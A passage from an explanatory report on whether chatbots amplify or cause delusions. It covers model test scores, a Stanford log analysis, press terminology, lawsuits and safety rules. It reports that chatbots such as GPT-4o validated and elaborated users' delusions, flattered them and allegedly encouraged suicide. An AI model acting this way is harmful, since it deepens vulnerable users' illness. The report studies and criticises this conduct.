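| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The transcript made some models worse and others better. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 without the transcript to 2.12 with all of it. Grok was already risky without any transcript. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. These two models were more likely to treat Lee's ideas as signs of illness when they had more of the conversation. A long delusional conversation therefore doesn't have to lead to amplification. A test that stopped after one message would have missed much of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

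The raters distinguished between validating a delusion (accepting it as true) and elaborating it (adding something new). GPT-4o mostly validated, while Grok and Gemini did a lot of both. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, which was safer advice, but it told him they protected his ability to record "glitches" in the simulation. This gave him another reason to believe in the simulation.

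Flattery was a poor guide to risk, because some of the most harmful replies contained no praise but took the delusion for granted. In the Stanford logs, the share of chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion (29.4%) is therefore probably more important than the share that were sycophantic in some way (70%).

The test used one fictional patient with one main delusion, and usually only one reply from each model to each message. It also ran the models through their developer interface, but most people use an app, which may behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the interface with the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Developers have released newer models since December 2025, so the table does not show which chatbot is safest now.

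### Amplified or caused?

The evidence supports "amplified" better than "caused", at least for people who already have a delusion or are starting to develop one. In the Stanford logs, chatbots endorsed delusions in real conversations, and the two experiments show that different replies to the same kind of user can encourage or discourage delusional talk. Together, these findings make it likely that some chatbots, GPT-4o in particular, strengthened some people's delusions, but they do not show by how much, or that anyone became more ill as a result.

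There is much less evidence about people who were well to begin with. The simulated users whose scores rose were based on people who already wrote about unusual experiences, and Lee was depressed and felt detached from reality from the start. The 19 people in the Stanford study may also have had earlier problems. In 15 of their logs, the software labeled at least five messages as mentioning that the user had a mental disorder, including self-diagnosed ones. But human raters confirmed only 6 of the 10 labels they checked, and the disorder could have been a condition such as anxiety, which is not a sign of psychosis.

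The simulated users who talked about everyday subjects did not become more delusional. This is weak evidence that chatbots are safe for healthy people, because nothing in those conversations encouraged a delusion. A better test would have a chatbot introduce an unusual belief to a user who has none.

Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that elaborates heavily could draw in someone without the usual risk factors, much as a cult does, because the person trusts the source, but nobody has tested this. The user who believed they could see into the future might be an example, since the belief grew out of the chatbot's mistake about physics. However, the study has no medical records to show whether that person was well beforehand.

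## How the press used the labels in March 2026, and what the choice affects

The first press reports on the *Lancet Psychiatry* paper, which argued for "AI-associated delusions", appeared a few days before Moore and colleagues released their analysis of the 19 users' chat logs on 17 March 2026. That analysis was about "delusional spirals", so reporters had to decide what to call the same kind of case twice in one month.

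The *Guardian* covered the Lancet paper on 14 March, and other outlets drew on its report. Digi Bangla Tech published *Study Warns AI Chatbots May Reinforce Delusions in Vulnerable Users* (2026) a day later. Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots may reinforce delusional thinking* and *Scientists warn chatbots may deepen psychosis* (2026), from the Slovak publisher Statement, are also short news items. Sim wrote a longer article for DIGIT.

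Singh summarised a *Financial Times* report on the Stanford study for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, in *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*. Patriquin (2026) interviewed Jared Moore about the study for the Canadian business site *The Logic*, in *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*. Dupré (2026) also interviewed Moore, for *Futurism*, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. Small (2026) briefly summarised the study for *Entrepreneur*, in *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing*.

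The first four rows of the table are about the Lancet paper and the rest are about the Stanford study.

| Article | Date | Noun in headline | Noun in text | Verbs for the chatbot's effect | Hedge about vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digi Bangla Tech | 15 March | Delusions | Delusions | Reinforce, create | Particular risk for vulnerable people |
| Digital Watch | Undated | Delusional thinking | Delusional thinking, delusions | Reinforce, amplify | No clear evidence of psychosis without prior vulnerability |
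| Sim, DIGIT | Undated | AI-associated delusions | Delusions, AI psychosis | Encourage, amplify | Cases "only confirmed" in vulnerable people |
| Statement | By 4 April | Psychosis | Delusional thinking | Deepen, exacerbate | Mainly people already prone to psychotic symptoms |
| Singh, *Business Standard* | 18 March | Delusions | Delusional thinking | Mirror, strengthen | "Vulnerable users" in the subheading |
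| Patriquin, *The Logic* | 19 March | Delusions | Delusions | Encourage | "Potentially vulnerable people" |
| Small, *Entrepreneur* | 19 March | None | Delusional spirals, delusions | None | None |
| Dupré, *Futurism* | 20 March | Delusional users | Delusional spirals, psychosis | Reinforce, stoke, fuel | None |

Six of the eight headlines contain "delusions" or "delusional", one contains "psychosis" and none contains "AI psychosis". Eight articles are far too few to show which terms the press as a whole used. All are in English, most come from small outlets, and some rely on another outlet's reporting.

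There is also too little evidence to credit Hamilton Morrin's group with the result. Only Sim, of the eight, puts the group's full term in a headline, and Sim also gives Morrin's reason for it. Digital Watch says that "some" have used the phrase, so its readers would not learn that the paper argues for it.

Perhaps headline writers simply take the noun from the paper they are covering. The Stanford paper has "Delusional Spirals" in its title. In October, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a paper with "Artificial Intelligence Psychosis" in its title, and "AI psychosis" then appeared, in quotation marks, in Dolan's headline and in Lee's (2026) Korean headline, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?").

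### Where "AI psychosis" survived

The popular label was still in use in March, often in tags and web addresses. *Futurism* filed Dupré's article on "delusional users" under the tag "ai psychosis". *The Logic* used "psychosis" in its article's web address but not in the text. Stephen (2026) quotes a Sky News item of 27 March, *The AI delusion problem is bigger than we thought*, which mentions "what some are calling 'AI psychosis'". Tags and web addresses help people find an article, so an editor who doubts the popular term still has a reason to use it there.

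*Fortune* did the reverse. On 7 March, *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) covered the Danish search of psychiatric records. The second half of the headline refers to research on "how dangerous AI psychosis really is", with no quotation marks around "AI psychosis", but the article is mostly about delusions and mania getting worse in people who were already ill.

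A search of existing patients' records can't show how dangerous "AI psychosis" is. Gioino also writes that chatbots relieved loneliness in "only 32 documented cases" out of nearly 54,000, but doesn't mention that 38 patients had documented harm. Someone who saw both numbers might get a different impression of the study.

In DIGIT, Sim applies the label more broadly as the article goes on. Sim first puts "AI psychosis" in quotation marks and explains why Morrin prefers a narrower term. Later, Sim drops the quotation marks and describes the lawyer Jay Edelson as a leading figure in "AI psychosis cases". The examples include the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Sim doesn't mention a delusion in either case.

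Nielsen and Osler also list Raine's death among the best-known cases that people call AI psychosis. His parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", which could be true even if he had never been psychotic.

### A Personal View becomes a study

All four articles on the Lancet paper call it a "study", and Digital Watch also calls it a "scientific review". The paper is a Personal View, an argued opinion, and its cases came from 20 news stories. Digital Watch and Sim say that Morrin worked from media reports, but many people who read the word "study" will still imagine researchers examining patients.

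Sim goes further and writes that Morrin's findings "confirmed that AI can encourage delusions". But the paper relied on a collection of news stories, much the same coverage that had appeared in 2025, so it couldn't confirm what they reported. Someone who had doubted that coverage could easily have taken the headlines of March 2026 as independent support for it.

"Study" is the right word for the Stanford paper, but some reporting made its results sound more general than they are. *Entrepreneur*'s subheading refers to "many people" falling into delusional spirals. The study covered 19 people, and Patriquin reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, referred 12 of them. Singh includes OpenAI's objection that the researchers selected people who reported harm and that the results do not reflect typical use. That is a fair objection to treating the percentages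 as typical, but it doesn't excuse what the chatbots wrote to these 19 people.

Press reports also changed some of the study's details. Patriquin writes in the first sentence that chatbots showed signs of delusions in nearly half of their conversations, but the figure is a share of messages, including those the users wrote. Small writes that the study did not specify which chatbots were involved, although Moore and colleagues identified GPT-4o as the model behind most of the messages they could trace.

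### From "mirror" to "create"

The word "induced" does not appear in any of the eight headlines or opening paragraphs. The verbs that do appear amount to quite different claims, and a reader could easily miss the difference.

"Mirror" and "encourage" describe what a chatbot wrote, which anyone with the chat logs can check. "Reinforce", "deepen" and "fuel" describe a change in the user, which is much harder to establish from logs. "Create" means the delusion would not have existed without the chatbot. Digi Bangla Tech uses "create" in its first sentence, but its headline uses the weaker "reinforce", which is closer to the paper.

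Moore cautiously told *Futurism* that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. Dupré concludes more firmly that there is a "growing consensus that chatbots can indeed fuel mental health crises". A *New York Post* story, which the blog Awesome Capital reposted as *Chatbots fueling delusions, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachments in users* (2026), opens by stating without qualification that chatbots "are fueling delusions".

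Universities' own headlines were no more cautious. The verb "trigger" in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026) is stronger than the one Moore used, although Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* has no causal verb. The UCSF psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says that "AI-associated psychosis" is the better term, but the headline of the UCSF article that reports his view has "AI psychosis", without quotation marks.

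On 23 March, *MIT Technology Review* took up the difference between causing and amplifying a delusion in *The hardest question to answer about AI-fueled delusions* (O'Donnell, 2026). The word "fueled" in the headline leaves the question open, because it can mean that AI worsened an existing delusion or that the delusion would not have developed without it. A website that previews the article has added an AI-written summary that uses "induced" instead, in the phrase "AI-induced harmful interactions".

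A headline published three months later overstated more clearly. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) reported on a paper about design features that "may reinforce" delusional spirals. "Proposes" is accurate, but "really causes" wrongly implies that someone knows the cause.

Coverage can also understate the chatbot's role. Lee says chatbot use worsened the symptoms of all 28 patients in the Vanderbilt records study, but later reports that the researchers rated the chatbot as the catalyst for new symptoms in three of them.

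The boldest claim that chatbots cause delusions dates from 1976. Joseph Weizenbaum had created ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s, and many of its users felt a connection with it. An article from McGill University quotes his warning that very brief use of such a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Weizenbaum seems to have been using "delusional" in its everyday sense. A psychiatrist who wrote the same sentence today would be making a much stronger claim, for which there is no evidence yet.

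### Did the press help?

Reporters found these cases before psychiatrists published any, so Morrin's group had to start from news stories.

News coverage also changed what doctors knew about at least one patient. A newspaper article led the Danish student to come forward, and the student's psychiatrist read the full chat log only after that.

John Torous objects that people now apply the label "AI psychosis" to every case that involves AI, which obscures the real cases. In the Harvard Gazette, he still calls cases in which AI is the catalyst the "truest form of AI psychosis", but he thinks they are very hard to prove, especially from media reports.

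Both views can be right. The newspapers helped mainly by describing what happened to people, and psychiatrists would have noticed those stories under almost any name. The label's drawback is easier to see in an article like DIGIT's. If people keep seeing "AI psychosis" in stories about suicides and shootings, a woman whose husband has quietly come to believe that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission may not realize the term could apply to him.

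### Lawsuits

The coverage has had effects, but nobody has shown that the choice of label has had any. Most claims about its effects, including those about the courts, are predictions.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, whose allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. According to Patriquin, the plaintiffs claim that conversations with ChatGPT "caused delusional behaviour" and led to mental health crises.

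A Californian man with bipolar disorder makes a different claim in a lawsuit from July 2026. He says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him "deeper into those delusions" and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI replied that its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026). *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the complaint as reportedly the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people.

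The lawsuit complains that ChatGPT lacked safeguards for someone in his condition, so his diagnosis is part of the argument. The diagnosis would seriously weaken a claim that ChatGPT had made a healthy man ill.

American law generally allows people to claim damages when somebody negligently makes an existing illness worse, but only for the worsening. Suppose a plaintiff with bipolar disorder spent five weeks in hospital after months of conversations with a chatbot, and would have spent one week there without them. The dispute would be about the other four weeks. Proving what would have happened without the chatbot is still difficult, but the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it caused the disorder.

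Neither label would settle such a case. A medical record with the words "AI-induced psychosis" might impress a jury, but an expert for the company could point out that no diagnostic manual contains the term. The company might prefer "AI-associated delusions" because it could use that term without conceding that the chatbot caused the delusions. A dated transcript would probably be more useful to either side than a label.

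*You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reports on another lawsuit from July, which alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. *Futurism* again tagged the article "ai psychosis", although its summary of the case refers to "religious delusions". If ChatGPT did write the words in the headline, a court could consider how dangerous they were without deciding what to call her illness.

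The number of lawsuits has kept growing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the states' allegations and five private complaints. Many of the states' allegations echo earlier ones against Meta over social media. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three lawsuits over the death of a 15-year-old and harms to mental health. Calling all these cases "AI psychosis" would be the mistake that Torous describes.

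### Safety rules

In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states asked AI companies for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They made this request without needing either label, because they described what chatbots produce rather than what is wrong with the people who use them.

"Delusional outputs" is an odd phrase, since a delusion is a belief that a person holds. A chatbot that tells a man he has supernatural powers is producing false text, but it isn't mentally ill. The wording is still practical for regulators, because they can read the text without examining the user.

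The Stanford researchers' proposals work the same way. According to Small, they include banning chatbots from calling themselves sentient or expressing romantic interest in users. Such a rule would protect a user with schizophrenia and apply equally to a lonely user with no illness. It might also annoy adults who enjoy a romantic chatbot and understand what it is.

The choice of term would matter more for rules that depend on the user's condition. The American Psychological Association reports that psychologists are pushing for safeguards to protect vulnerable users, and a company would need a way to recognise those users. Adam Chekroud, a psychiatry professor at Yale who also runs a mental health company, told *Fortune* that chatbots should assess a user over several messages and judge whether the person needs a human clinician.

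A developer who designed that assessment around "delusions" would look for fixed, false beliefs. The assessment might then miss a man who has slept three hours a night for a week and keeps sending excited plans for a new company, none of them impossible. An assessment designed around "psychosis" could miss him too, because he may be manic without being psychotic. A safeguard that also checked for sleeplessness and racing ideas would be more likely to catch him. Researchers could test this prediction with simulated users.

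### What doctors ask and record

Søren Dinesen Østergaard told *Fortune* he would encourage colleagues to ask patients more about their chatbot use and its consequences. He fears the Danish records show only "the tip of the iceberg". Lee makes the same point about the Vanderbilt figures.

This gap in the records is well documented, but there is no evidence that one label would close it better than another. The Vanderbilt researchers searched for any words related to AI and then, as Lee reports, read the notes themselves, so they did not depend on doctors using the right term. They could find a patient from the phrase "talks to ChatGPT all night" just as well as from "AI psychosis", but they would miss a patient whose notes didn't mention AI.

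The choice of label could affect future case counts if hospitals searched their records for only one term. Some doctors would write "AI psychosis", others "AI-associated delusions", and others only "mania", so the count would partly depend on which journals the doctors read. It would be safer to record which chatbot the patient used, for how long, what it wrote about the patient's beliefs, and whether the symptoms began before the chatbot use. Those facts would still be useful if psychiatrists later abandoned both terms.

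### Stigma

Nielsen and Osler warn that people may hide an attachment to a chatbot for fear of being called psychotic. This prediction is plausible, but they present no data on how users react to the label.

Patriquin reports that the Human Line Project has helped 357 people since its founding in March 2025, so some people do come forward. That number can't show whether the label puts people off, because it leaves out those who stayed silent out of shame. People may also find it easier to approach a group whose members have had the same experience than to tell a psychiatrist.

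"Delusions" may not be a kinder word than "psychosis". *Futurism*'s headline about "delusional users" defines people by a symptom, and in everyday speech "delusional" is an insult. A man who isn't sure whether his chatbot is conscious might be as reluctant to hear that he has an "AI-associated delusion" as "AI psychosis".

This question would be fairly cheap to study. Researchers could give several hundred chatbot users the same description of a man who believes that a chatbot has given him a mission, randomly varying only the label, then ask them whether they would tell a friend or a doctor if the same thing happened to them. Answers about an imaginary situation are an imperfect guide to what people do when ill, but they would be better than guessing which label causes more shame.
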